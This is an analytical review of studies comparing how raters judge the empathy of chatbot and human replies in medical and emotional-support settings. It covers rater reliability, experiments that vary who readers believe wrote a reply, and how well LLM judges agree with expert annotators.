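Averaging makes up for much of the low agreement in the intensive-care study. With a single-rater ICC of 0.283, the mean of 30 health professionals has a reliability of 0.92, but the mean of three reaches only 0.54. Nobody can check whether the raters in the Reddit study agreed any better than this. If they didn't, the chatbot's overall lead across 195 questions would still hold, but the label "empathetic" would be unreliable for individual replies, as would the count of 88 empathetic chatbot replies against nine from clinicians.

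### What an average advantage can show

When two rater groups disagree about which author is better, the average depends on how much weight each group gets. Let $d_P$ be the chatbot's lead among patients, $d_C$ its lead among clinicians, and $w$ the weight on the patients:

$$d = w\,d_P + (1 - w)\,d_C$$

For the decision-making messages in the cancer study, $d_P$ is −1.37 and $d_C$ is +0.31, so the doctors score higher than GPT-4 when patients' ratings get more than about 18% of the weight. For the education messages, GPT-4 scores higher unless patients' ratings get more than 96%. With equal weights, GPT-4 would therefore score higher on education but lower on decisions, and a single overall average would hide both results.

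The value of $w$ expresses whose judgment should count, so more data about the replies cannot determine it. So far, researchers have mostly set it by whom they recruited. Most of the studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues used health professionals as raters, and only four used patients as proxies. The 0.87 therefore largely measures how professionals judge messages written to patients.

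A hospital that wants its doctors to start from chatbot drafts can reasonably expect that colleagues will not find the drafts cold. It cannot assume that patients will agree, or correct for the difference by lowering the scores slightly, because patients may rate the chatbot either higher or lower than doctors do. People with lupus who read English replies saw a much larger chatbot advantage than their doctors did. Chinese cancer patients who read advice about treatment saw a large chatbot disadvantage, while oncologists saw a small advantage.

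The average also reflects raters' guesses about who wrote each reply, because the blinding in these studies was weak. Length alone gives raters a clue when a 211-word reply appears beside a 52-word one. Bai and colleagues removed only disclaimers and advice to seek professional help from GPT-4's replies. Kokita and colleagues acknowledge that style may have revealed who wrote the replies and that they did not check whether it had. If the cancer patients recognised GPT-4's style and disliked the idea of a machine advising on treatment, their ratings partly reflected their view of the author. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that varies the stated author independently of the text. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reports such an experiment with the Reddit replies.

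## Experiments that change who the rater thinks wrote the reply

Ruben and colleagues drew 65 of the 195 Reddit questions at random and kept the physician's and the chatbot's reply to each. They told some readers the truth about who had written a reply and told others the opposite. Because both physician and chatbot replies appeared under both labels, the researchers could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed author.

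### Crossing the text with the label

This two-by-two design combines two true authors with two stated authors, which produces four groups. The 1,454 American adults in the analysis each read one question and one reply. They imagined being the patient, which makes them proxy raters, and scored the reply from 1 to 5 on the empathy question from the original Reddit study.

| | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" | Label effect |
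|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's text | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| Physician's text | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| Lead of the chatbot's text | 1.07 | 0.97 | |

The rows are the kinds of text and the columns are the labels. The physician label raised ratings by 0.30 points on average, and the chatbot's text raised them by about a full point. The label's effect was 0.35 points for one kind of text and 0.25 for the other, but that difference could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the label helped one kind more than the other.

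If researchers had only disclosed the true authors, they would have compared 3.30 with 2.58 and found a lead of 0.72. They could not have separated the lead of about 1.02 for the words from the penalty of about 0.30 for the label.

Chatbot text that readers believed a physician had written received the highest average score, 3.65. A clinic could not honestly reproduce that score, because it would have to mislead patients about who wrote the reply. Ruben and colleagues consider it an ethical imperative to tell patients when a chatbot has helped write a reply.

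The physician label also raised every other rating. It added 0.36 points to trust, 0.30 to how much readers would like a doctor to answer them that way, and a little under 0.2 to the perceived quality of the information.

The advantage of the chatbot's words is less certain than it looks in the table. In a separate comparison of the same replies, Ruben and colleagues report averages of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for the physicians, a lead of only 0.65. Each average should lie between the two cell means it combines, but neither does, and Ruben and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

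Eleven trained students coded the replies for 13 features of the text that might explain the higher scores, using a three-point scale. Five or six students coded each reply. They did not know who had written the replies, and nobody had mentioned chatbots to them. The widest gap was in how rushed the replies seemed, with the physicians' averaging 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. The chatbot's replies scored much higher for active listening (2.41 against 1.56), collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42) and encouraging follow-up (2.71 against 1.61). The gaps were smaller for validating the patient's emotions (1.81 against 1.19) and for reassurance (1.75 against 1.46).

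The chatbot's advantage therefore came more from seeming to have read the question and taken time over it than from emotional phrases. A 17-word reply will almost always look rushed, so these codes probably also reflect the difference in length. When Ruben and colleagues grouped the features into broader components, these explained 62% of the variance in empathy scores for the physicians' replies but only 22% for the chatbot's. Most of the variation in the chatbot's scores was either noise or due to something the students had not coded.

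### The same words under different labels

A simpler design varies only the label on a single text. This measures the label's effect directly, but it cannot show how that effect compares with the effect of better writing.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, had ChatGPT draft answers to four medical questions, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. A physician then edited the drafts. In the first of two studies, 1,050 people read all four answers under one of three labels: a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. Readers rated the answers as more empathetic under the physician label than under the AI label, with a standardised mean difference (Cohen's d) of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). The pattern was the same in the second study, which had 1,230 participants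 representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity.

The joint label did no better than the AI label. In Kokita and colleagues' intensive care study, the highest-rated replies were chatbot drafts that doctors had revised. An honest label for those replies would have to mention both the doctor and the chatbot, and on this evidence it would lower their ratings about as much as an AI label would.

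The labels did not change how easy the advice seemed to understand, so readers did not mark down AI-labelled advice on everything. They found it less reliable, by about as much as they found it less empathetic, and in the UK study they also said they were less willing to follow it. But when Reis and colleagues offered them a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice, 18.5% of the AI group saved the link, compared with 19.3% of the physician group.

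Participants in those studies read other people's questions, but in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their own emotional situations. An AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers labelled them as coming from either a person or an AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. They also felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

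Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, quotes an effect of d = 0.34 for the first study in that series. Zhao repeated the study as a class project with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found d = 0.47. The final analysis included only 272 participants, so the estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect has grown, but it suggests that better models have not removed it.

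The size of the effect depended on what the reply expressed. In one study in the series, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the AI wrote replies that each emphasised one component of empathy. The label made almost no difference when the reply emphasised understanding. When it emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them, people rated it higher if they thought it came from a human.

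### When raters know the true authors

An AI label lowers the score, but the AI's reply may still score higher than a person's. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova and colleagues report four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They scored both replies for compassion on a five-point scale. In two of the experiments, about half the participants saw who had written each reply.

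| Human writers | AI's lead with authors hidden | AI's lead with authors shown |
|---|---|---|
| Five online writers chosen for their compassionate replies | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Five trained crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Telling raters who wrote the replies removed more than half of the AI's lead both times, but not all of it. Raters also chose the AI's reply over the crisis volunteers' less often, on average 62% of the time when they knew who wrote the replies and 74% when they did not. In a smaller final experiment, where everyone knew who wrote the replies, the AI again scored higher, by 0.50 points.

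Ovsyannikova and colleagues used only true labels, so no rater saw a GPT-4 reply labeled as human-written. The AI's lead could have shrunk because its replies were rated lower, the human replies were rated higher, or both. Seeing the two labels side by side may also have encouraged raters to give the human replies higher ratings.

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people how well a reply addressed to them made them feel heard. According to the summary by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies overall, but accurately labeled replies did equally well whether a person or an AI had written them. If so, the penalty for the AI label was about as large as the advantage of the AI's words. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, the penalty was less than a third as large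 as the advantage.

PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* describes a comparison of therapy transcripts. Raters found the AI's transcripts more empathetic at first, but found the human ones more empathetic once they knew the true authors. The result of disclosure therefore depends on both how much better the AI's words are and how much readers care who wrote them, which vary separately.

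### A smaller effect in relationship advice

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text is limited. The study used 100 texts giving advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, 50 written by people and 50 by GPT-4. Each participant read five texts, all with the same authorship label regardless of who had written them, and rated cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy separately, along with overall quality.

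GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice for quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, but not for emotional empathy. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any measure. In the second, with 500 participants, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21).

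Their conclusion depends partly on a strict threshold. They counted a result as significant only if its P value was below .01, and the label effect on motivational empathy in the second experiment had a P value of .012. The results were also more consistent in direction than the word "limited" suggests. In both experiments, the average was higher under the human label than under the AI label on all four measures and for both kinds of text. These 16 comparisons are not independent, though, because each person supplied several of the ratings.

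In the second experiment, the label changed ratings on the three empathy questions by 0.19 to 0.33 points. Ruben and colleagues found a difference of 0.30 points on a scale of the same length, so the two teams' results differ less than their conclusions.

### Why the sizes differ

The table brings the estimates together. The figures for Festor and colleagues average the effects on human-written and AI-written texts.

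| Experiment | What raters scored | Advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues, chatbot's text | Empathy or bedside manner | 0.35 points |
| Ruben and colleagues, physician's text | Empathy or bedside manner | 0.25 points |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | Empathy | d = 0.27 |
| Reis and colleagues, second study | Empathy | d of at least 0.21 |
| Rubin, Li and colleagues, opening study | Empathy | d = 0.34 |
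| Zhao | Empathy | d = 0.47 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, online writers | Compassion | AI's lead falls by 0.38 points |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, crisis volunteers | Compassion | AI's lead falls by 0.45 points |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Cognitive, emotional, motivational empathy | 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 points |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Cognitive, emotional, motivational empathy | 0.19, 0.33, 0.20 points |

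Some of the published figures differ far more than these. Ruben and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.17 for the label, which they call large, while Reis and colleagues report 0.02. Partial eta squared compares the variation that a factor produces with the variation left unexplained:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{label}}}{SS_{\text{label}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squares, the usual measure of variation. The unexplained part seems to differ between the two papers because Reis and colleagues analysed individual people, while Ruben and colleagues appear to have analysed averages, one per question in each of the four groups. Their test has 59 error degrees of freedom, which would fit 60 questions, whereas 1,454 individuals in four groups would give 1,450.

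The standard deviations support the same conclusion. For the chatbot's text, the standard deviation is 0.73 under the chatbot label, with about four raters per question, and 0.51 under the physician label, with about seven. Averages vary less when they combine more ratings, whereas the spread of individual ratings would not depend on the number of ratings.

Averaging ratings makes the label look more powerful without changing its effect on any reader. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, roughly what Festor and colleagues found for human-written advice. The 0.30-point label effect is then a d of 0.25. With two equal groups, $\eta_p^2$ is about $d^2/(d^2+4)$, or 0.015, which is close to the figure from Reis and colleagues. If the analyst first averages seven ratings, the standard deviation due to random differences between raters shrinks to $1.2/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.45.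 The same 0.30 points are then two-thirds of a standard deviation. The effect sizes of 0.17 and 0.02 could therefore reflect nearly the same effect on people.

The remaining differences are harder to dismiss, and one source of them is the wording of the questions. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". A reader who believes the author is a machine has an obvious reason to answer no. For cognitive empathy, they asked whether the author seems to detect the person's emotional state, which many people think a machine can do. When researchers ask only about "empathy", each rater has to decide how much weight to give the emotional and cognitive kinds.

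The experiments also differed in how much the label mattered to participants. In the first study by Rubin, Li and colleagues, participants described something that had happened to them and waited a minute while a person or an AI supposedly wrote back. In the study by Festor and colleagues, participants read advice addressed to someone else, and many forgot the label.

Excluding participants who forget the label can leave the groups unbalanced. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 288 of 931 participants could not correctly recall what they had read about the reply's author. Excluding them left 218 people in the human-label group, 268 in the AI-label group and 155 in a group with no label. After the researchers made the label more prominent, only 103 of 616 participants failed to recall it, the human-label and AI-label groups were nearly equal in size, and the label effects on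 all three empathy questions grew.

Ruben and colleagues excluded far more people. They recruited 2,484 and kept 1,454, after removing anyone who failed an attention check, named the wrong author or could not summarise the patient's question. Of those kept, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started out about equal, the study kept roughly four in five people who saw the physician label and two in five who saw the chatbot label. The instructions mentioned a forum called AskDocs, so many readers may have assumed that a doctor was answering and missed the chatbot label.

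Random assignment makes groups comparable, but excluding this many people can make them differ again. The readers who noticed and remembered the chatbot label may have been more attentive than the others, or may have had stronger feelings about AI. If they disliked AI more than average, the figure of 0.30 is too high. An analysis that kept everyone would give a figure that is too low, because it would include people whom the label could not have affected. Reis and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, since they excluded nobody from their first study for forgetting the label and only 9.4% from their second.

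### What blinded raters assume

A rater who sees no label still has some belief about the author, and these experiments make it possible to work out how that belief affects a blinded comparison. Suppose a human author adds $L$ points to a rating and a rater's score rises in proportion to their confidence that a person wrote the reply. Let $p_H$ be the average confidence for human replies and $p_A$ for AI replies, and let $T$ be the lead that the AI's words would have if raters held the same belief about both authors. Then:

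$$\text{blinded lead} = T - L\,(p_H - p_A) \qquad\qquad \text{disclosed lead} = T - L$$

If raters always guess the author correctly, $p_H - p_A = 1$, so the blinded lead already includes the full penalty and disclosure doesn't change it. Disclosure reduces the AI's lead by the full $L$ when raters think a human wrote every reply, because then $p_H - p_A = 0$.

In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the AI lost 0.38 and 0.45 points when raters were told who wrote the replies. On this simple model, the blinded raters cannot have been both reliably identifying who wrote each reply and marking the AI down for it. The true label effect must also have been at least as large as those losses, unless raters were more likely to think a human wrote the AI's replies than the human replies.

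Festor and colleagues come closest to directly measuring readers' guesses about who wrote a text. An earlier group of readers had rated their texts from 1 (definitely AI-generated) to 5 (definitely human-written). The human texts averaged 4.87 and GPT-4's 4.40, so readers took both for human but were a little less sure about GPT-4's. The researchers had chosen the most human-sounding texts, and GPT-4 had been told to seem human, so readers would probably recognize ordinary chatbot replies as AI-generated more often.

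Participants who saw no label on these texts scored them, on average across the four measures and both kinds of text, 0.03 points lower than the human-label group and 0.11 points higher than the AI-label group. These differences are too small to prove anything, but they are what one would expect if readers assume a human author until they learn otherwise.

Rubin, Li and colleagues found that participants who suspected, without any prompting, that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathetic and supportive. Zhao found no clear sign of this in a much smaller sample. Since people who dislike a reply may be quicker to suspect an AI, the correlation does not show that suspicion lowers ratings.

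The blinded studies comparing clinicians and chatbots probably overstate how well a chatbot would do with patients who knew it had written the reply. A penalty of 0.30 would not erase a lead of more than a point, but it might erase a small one, such as the 0.22-point lead that lay raters gave GPT-5 over intensive-care doctors.

### A bias, or part of what empathy means

If people score the same words differently because of a label, the label may have biased them. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on the studies with Rubin, thinks the lower score reflects something real about empathy. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who worked on the experiments with Ovsyannikova, puts more weight on what the words do for the reader.

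The two accept the main findings. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review they both co-wrote, concludes that people rate AI-written language as more empathetic than human-written language but give lower ratings to text they believe an AI wrote. They disagree about how to interpret the second finding.

In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry argues that real empathy is a sign that the person offering it may stay close and help again. A low-effort or automated reply gives the recipient much less reason to expect this. If a nurse asks the patient with the biopsy letter, "What has been going through your mind since the letter came?", the patient has some reason to think that the nurse wants to hear the answer and may remember it at the next appointment. The patient has no such reason when a chatbot asks the same question. On this view, a patient who gives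 the chatbot a lower score for that reason has read the message correctly.

The effect of the joint label fits this account, because a doctor who lets a machine draft the reply has spent less effort on it. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments in which the human effort people perceived in a reply strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they saw in it. The studies by Rubin, Li and colleagues also fit the account, because the label mattered mainly when a reply expressed shared feeling or care.

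Most participants interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) said the basic difference between human and AI empathy lies in resonating and caring. One said that users persuade themselves the empathy is real because that makes it more comforting, which suggests that a reply can comfort someone who does not believe its author cares.

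In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom ask how a chatbot's seemingly empathetic expressions make people feel, and argue that these expressions could improve human welfare. They add that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that make people favor some sufferers over others. Ovsyannikova and colleagues similarly describe empathy as an interaction between two parties and not only an inner experience of the one who gives it. On this view, a reply can benefit the recipient even if its author feels nothing.

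They link the drop after disclosure to algorithm aversion, a general tendency to distrust the output of machines, and cite evidence that this aversion weakens as people gain experience. They also allow that the drop may come from legitimate skepticism, since an AI cannot really care. In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), Perry accepts that AI may help expand support services but insists that people still want a human when they need deep emotional connection.

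Neither account fits all the results. Reis and colleagues found that an AI label made identical medical advice seem less reliable but no harder to understand. A blanket dislike of machines should have affected both ratings, and the absence of care alone does not explain the lower reliability rating. Readers who cannot check medical advice have some reason to trust a physician more, but that judgment is about expertise and has little to do with compassion. Some of the apparent empathy penalty may come from this distrust carrying over into the empathy ratings.

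The experiments' setting is also a problem for Perry's account. The readers Ruben and colleagues recruited imagined receiving a single reply from a stranger on a forum. They had no future relationship to predict, yet the physician label still raised the scores they gave. Perry could answer that people learn to value human empathy in lasting relationships and then value it in strangers out of habit. If so, the habit is sensible in general, but it does little to help a reader predict what will happen after a one-off exchange.

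Whether the label effect is an error depends on what the rater was supposed to judge. The text alone shows whether the reply acknowledges the patient's fear, so a score for that should not change with the label. But the label is evidence about whether the author cares, and a rater judging that would be wrong to ignore it. A rating of "feeling comforted" describes the reader's own state, which a belief about the author can change. In APS's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Mark Davis, a psychologist who studies definitions of empathy, similarly asks whether people who credit AI with empathy mean that they feel understood or that they receive compassion.

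The question about "the empathy or bedside manner provided", which Ayers and colleagues wrote and Ruben and colleagues reused, does not specify whether raters should judge the reply's wording or its author's concern. A rater who judges the wording may ignore the author label, while one who judges the author's concern may mark the chatbot down. They would then score the same reply differently without disagreeing about anything in it.

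## How far annotators agree on empathy scales

Raters who interpret a question about "empathy or bedside manner" differently might agree more on narrower questions. The fullest evidence on this comes from Kumar and colleagues, who had communication experts, crowdworkers and language models answer 21 narrow questions from four empathy scales and measured agreement on each question separately. Their preprint came out in 2025 and the journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026.

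### Three experts, three models and a crowd

The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections. In every conversation, one party describes a problem and a human tries to help.

| Collection | Conversations | Median length | Crowd raters for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Online workers chatting about an emotional experience | 75 words | 2 |
| EPITOME | Posts and replies from Reddit mental-health forums | 72 words | 1 |
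| Perceived Empathy | A spoken account of a personal situation and one written reply | 226 words | 2 to 4 |
| Lend an Ear | Live chats about trouble at work, with a partner who was not a real person | 385 words | 2 to 11 |

Each expert answered every question for every conversation in the matching collection, which came to 1,050 ratings per expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same. Kumar and colleagues reused existing crowd ratings for three collections and recruited 150 crowdworkers to rate the fourth. They compared Gemini's scores and the crowd's average with the median of the three experts' scores.

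| Pairing | Median weighted kappa over 21 questions | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.58 | 0.11 to 0.84 |
| Experts' median and Gemini | 0.60 | 0.17 to 0.86 |
| Experts' median and crowd | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.70 |

The preprint gives the crowd's median as 0.33 in its results and 0.20 in its discussion. The 21 values it lists have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 looks like a mistake.

Gemini seems to match the experts, but the comparison flatters it. The experts' 0.58 compares one person with another, while Gemini's 0.60 compares it with the median of three people, which is a steadier target. Suppose that all experts are equally severe, that any two agree at $r = 0.58$, and that each expert's scores have a variance of 1. The average of three experts then has a variance of $(1+2r)/3$, and a fourth expert of the same quality would agree with that average at

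$$\frac{2r}{1 + (1 + 2r)/3} = \frac{1.16}{1.72} \approx 0.67$$

By this standard, Gemini falls a little short of an expert. The preprint's supplement gives a second set of figures for all three models with similar prompts, with medians of 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. The lower value for Gemini would make sense if these figures compare a model with one expert at a time, although the supplement is unclear on this. A Northwestern University press release, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), says the models judge "almost as well as human experts", which is fair for Gemini and Claude but generous for GPT-4o.

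Gemini also tended to agree with the experts on questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the kappas between Gemini and the experts correlated at 0.67 with the kappas among the experts. For the crowd, the correlation was 0.17.

### Features a rater can point to

Agreement varied far more between questions than the medians suggest. The table gives the weighted kappas for some of the questions, and the first numeric column shows the median of the three expert pairs.

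| Question | Expert and expert | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Warmth or concern (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
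| Communicating understanding, or "interpretations" (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed most about what they could see directly in the text. Advice contains a suggestion, and exploring someone's feelings usually takes a question. In the biopsy example, any reader can see that "What has been going through your mind since the letter came?" invites the patient to say more. It is harder to judge whether "anyone would be frightened" communicates an understanding of this patient's fear, because the rater has to infer what the writer understood.

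The low median of 0.29 for interpretations probably reflects one expert who read the question differently, rather than guessing by all three. The two pairings that included that expert reached 0.26 and 0.29, while the other two experts agreed at 0.62. The experts' answers about whether a supporter validated the partner's emotions show a milder version of the same pattern, with kappas of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.25.

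Discussion could resolve some of this disagreement. The experts received only a brief overview of each scale, whereas communication researchers normally train coders together until they reach a set level of agreement. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard their figures for expert agreement as a lower bound. They cite research on another scheme, Verbal Person Centeredness, in which trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73.

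Raters can agree closely on a scale item that measures compassion poorly. For example, two raters can agree perfectly that a reply contains a question, even if the question is perfunctory. The experts agreed least on the items about understanding, which are closer to what most people mean by empathy.

Many of the questions also overlap. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the answers to one question can be predicted from the answers to the others:

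$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

A VIF above 10 means that $R^2$, the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions explain, is above 90%. The experts' scores had a VIF above 10 on all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and on eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. An expert who thought a reply would make someone feel "understood" almost always thought it would also make them feel "validated", "accepted" and "seen".

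The overlap in Empathetic Dialogues is odder, because one of its questions is about fluency. Pairs of experts agreed on fluency at only 0.11 to 0.41, yet their fluency scores were highly predictable from their empathy and relevance scores. They seem to have formed one overall impression of a reply and used it to answer all three questions. If so, adding questions to a scale doesn't produce much more information, and the overall median of 0.58 partly counts the same impression several times, since Perceived Empathy supplies nine of the 21 questions.

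### What the crowd saw

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, which Kumar and colleagues call empathy inflation. The models' scores usually fell in between. Three of the Lend an Ear questions concern faults, such as dismissing emotions. If the crowdworkers were simply lenient, they would give higher scores than the experts on the other 18 questions and lower scores on those three. Higher scores on the faults as well would mean that they use the top of the scale more freely for every question.

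Leniency lowers a weighted kappa, but it cannot explain why crowdworkers put the same sentence in contradictory categories. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive. Four crowdworkers each chose a different category: validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions.

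In 48% of the conversations that the experts' median score marked as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the response. No two experts ever disagreed in that way. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because a dissenter is more likely among up to 11 crowdworkers than among three experts.

In the EPITOME conversations, crowdworkers judged that 50% of replies strongly expressed understanding, while experts judged that 20% did. The two groups sometimes relied on different sentences. In one reply to a lonely person, the experts chose "Being alone is difficult", which paraphrases the person's situation, and rated it as weak evidence of understanding. A crowdworker chose "I reconnected with an old friend" and rated it as strong evidence. Kumar and colleagues object that this sentence does not directly communicate anything about feelings. A lay reader could reasonably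 infer from it that the supporter has been through something similar.

Lay people can still recognise the qualities that experts look for. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), participants reliably identified replies that met the normative criteria as expressing more empathy. The crowdworkers may therefore have had more trouble sorting sentences into the experts' categories than telling a good reply from a poor one.

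Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their ratings closes the gap with experts, but their figures for training are more encouraging. The EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 annotations. Although only one of them rated each reply, their kappas with the experts averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the nine Perceived Empathy questions. On warmth or concern, they agreed with the experts' median (0.70) better than any two experts agreed with each other. EPITOME also has a simpler three-point scale and different conversations, so training may not explain the whole difference.

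### Why accuracy scores hide the disagreement

Researchers who test LLM judges often take the experts' median as the correct answer and report how often the model gets it right. A common measure is the F1 score. For a yes-or-no judgment, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of replies that both the model and the experts label empathetic, $FP$ is the number that only the model labels empathetic, and $FN$ is the number that only the experts label empathetic. On a scale with several points, analysts can calculate an F1 for each score and average the results, or choose a cut-off that turns the scale into a yes-or-no judgment.

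The F1 between two raters can change widely depending on how their scores are grouped. Rater A scored four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B scored the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their weighted kappa is 0.71. If A's scores count as correct, B's F1 for exact scores is zero, because B never matches A. If any score of 2 or more counts as empathetic, B's F1 is 0.86. It drops to 0.67 with a cut-off of 4 and to zero with a cut-off of 5.

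The same thing happened in Kumar and colleagues' data. When they compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 for exact scores was 16.4 out of 100. When they split the scores at a cut-off, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they put it. The crowd's weighted kappa with the experts' median on that question was 0.18, so a researcher could report an F1 of 94.7 for raters who barely agreed with the experts.

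F1 also depends on the number of points on the scale, because exact matches are rarer on longer scales. The experts' F1 scores averaged 63.9 on EPITOME's three-point scale and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, even though their weighted kappas were higher on average for Perceived Empathy.

A more basic problem is that F1 requires a correct answer to score against. If the experts agree at 0.29, a model that disagrees with their median may still agree with one of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore judge a model by whether it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) similarly treats ratings from three people with psychiatric training as a baseline for LLM judges, not as ground truth.

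### How much one lay rating reveals

Most researchers who compared chatbots with people asked each rater only one or a few broad questions. The first experiment by Festor and colleagues shows how reliable a single answer of that kind is. A statistical model divided the variation in the ratings of relationship advice into parts due to the rater and the text, and a remainder. The last two columns show the results of applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the text's share.

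| Question | Due to rater | Due to text | Reliability of three ratings | Reliability of fifteen ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 28.6% | 19.1% | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Cognitive empathy | 27.3% | 21.5% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Emotional empathy | 32.2% | 18.8% | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Motivational empathy | 29.2% | 21.1% | 0.45 | 0.80 |

For every question, ratings depended more on the rater than on the response being rated. The gap was widest for emotional empathy, where raters judged whether the author seemed to share the advisee's feelings.

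The share of rating variance due to the text is also the reliability of a single rating when different people rate different texts. For cognitive empathy it is about 0.22, so a single score is very weak evidence that one piece of advice is better than another. Averaging three ratings, the number Ayers and colleagues used for each Reddit reply, would raise the reliability to 0.45.

Festor and colleagues planned to collect fifteen ratings of each text under each label, which would have given a reliability of 0.80. After they excluded participants who forgot the label or failed attention checks, roughly seven to twelve ratings remained for each text under each label, giving a reliability of about 0.66 to 0.77. That is adequate for comparing 50 human texts with 50 from GPT-4, but less so for ranking individual texts.

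These figures leave out the average difference between the human and GPT-4 texts, because the statistical model treated the true author as a fixed effect, separate from the variation among texts. They therefore describe how well ratings distinguish between texts from the same kind of author, such as two drafts a developer is comparing from the same chatbot. GPT-4's advice scored about half a point higher for cognitive empathy. Counting that difference as variation among texts would raise the reliability of one rating to about 0.26, and of fifteen to about 0.84.

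About half of the variation in cognitive empathy ratings came from neither the rater's general tendency nor the text's general quality. This half includes both careless clicks and cases where a particular text struck a particular reader as unusually kind or cold. Nobody rated the same text twice, so the data cannot separate the two.

Some of the differences between raters were systematic. Raters with more favorable attitudes to AI gave higher scores on all four questions. Raters' own empathy, as measured by a questionnaire, made no difference to the scores they gave.

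A single lay rating in this experiment was much less reliable than a single expert rating in the study by Kumar and colleagues, where the typical kappa was 0.58. The difference in expertise is one possible reason. Another is that all the texts were human-sounding advice about a break-up, so raters saw less variety. A third is that the question about cognitive empathy resembles the questions about understanding on which the experts agreed least.

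### From human supporters to chatbot replies

Kumar and colleagues used only conversations in which the supporter was human. They excluded the Perceived Empathy collection's replies from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Their figures therefore describe agreement about human attempts at comfort, both skilled and clumsy.

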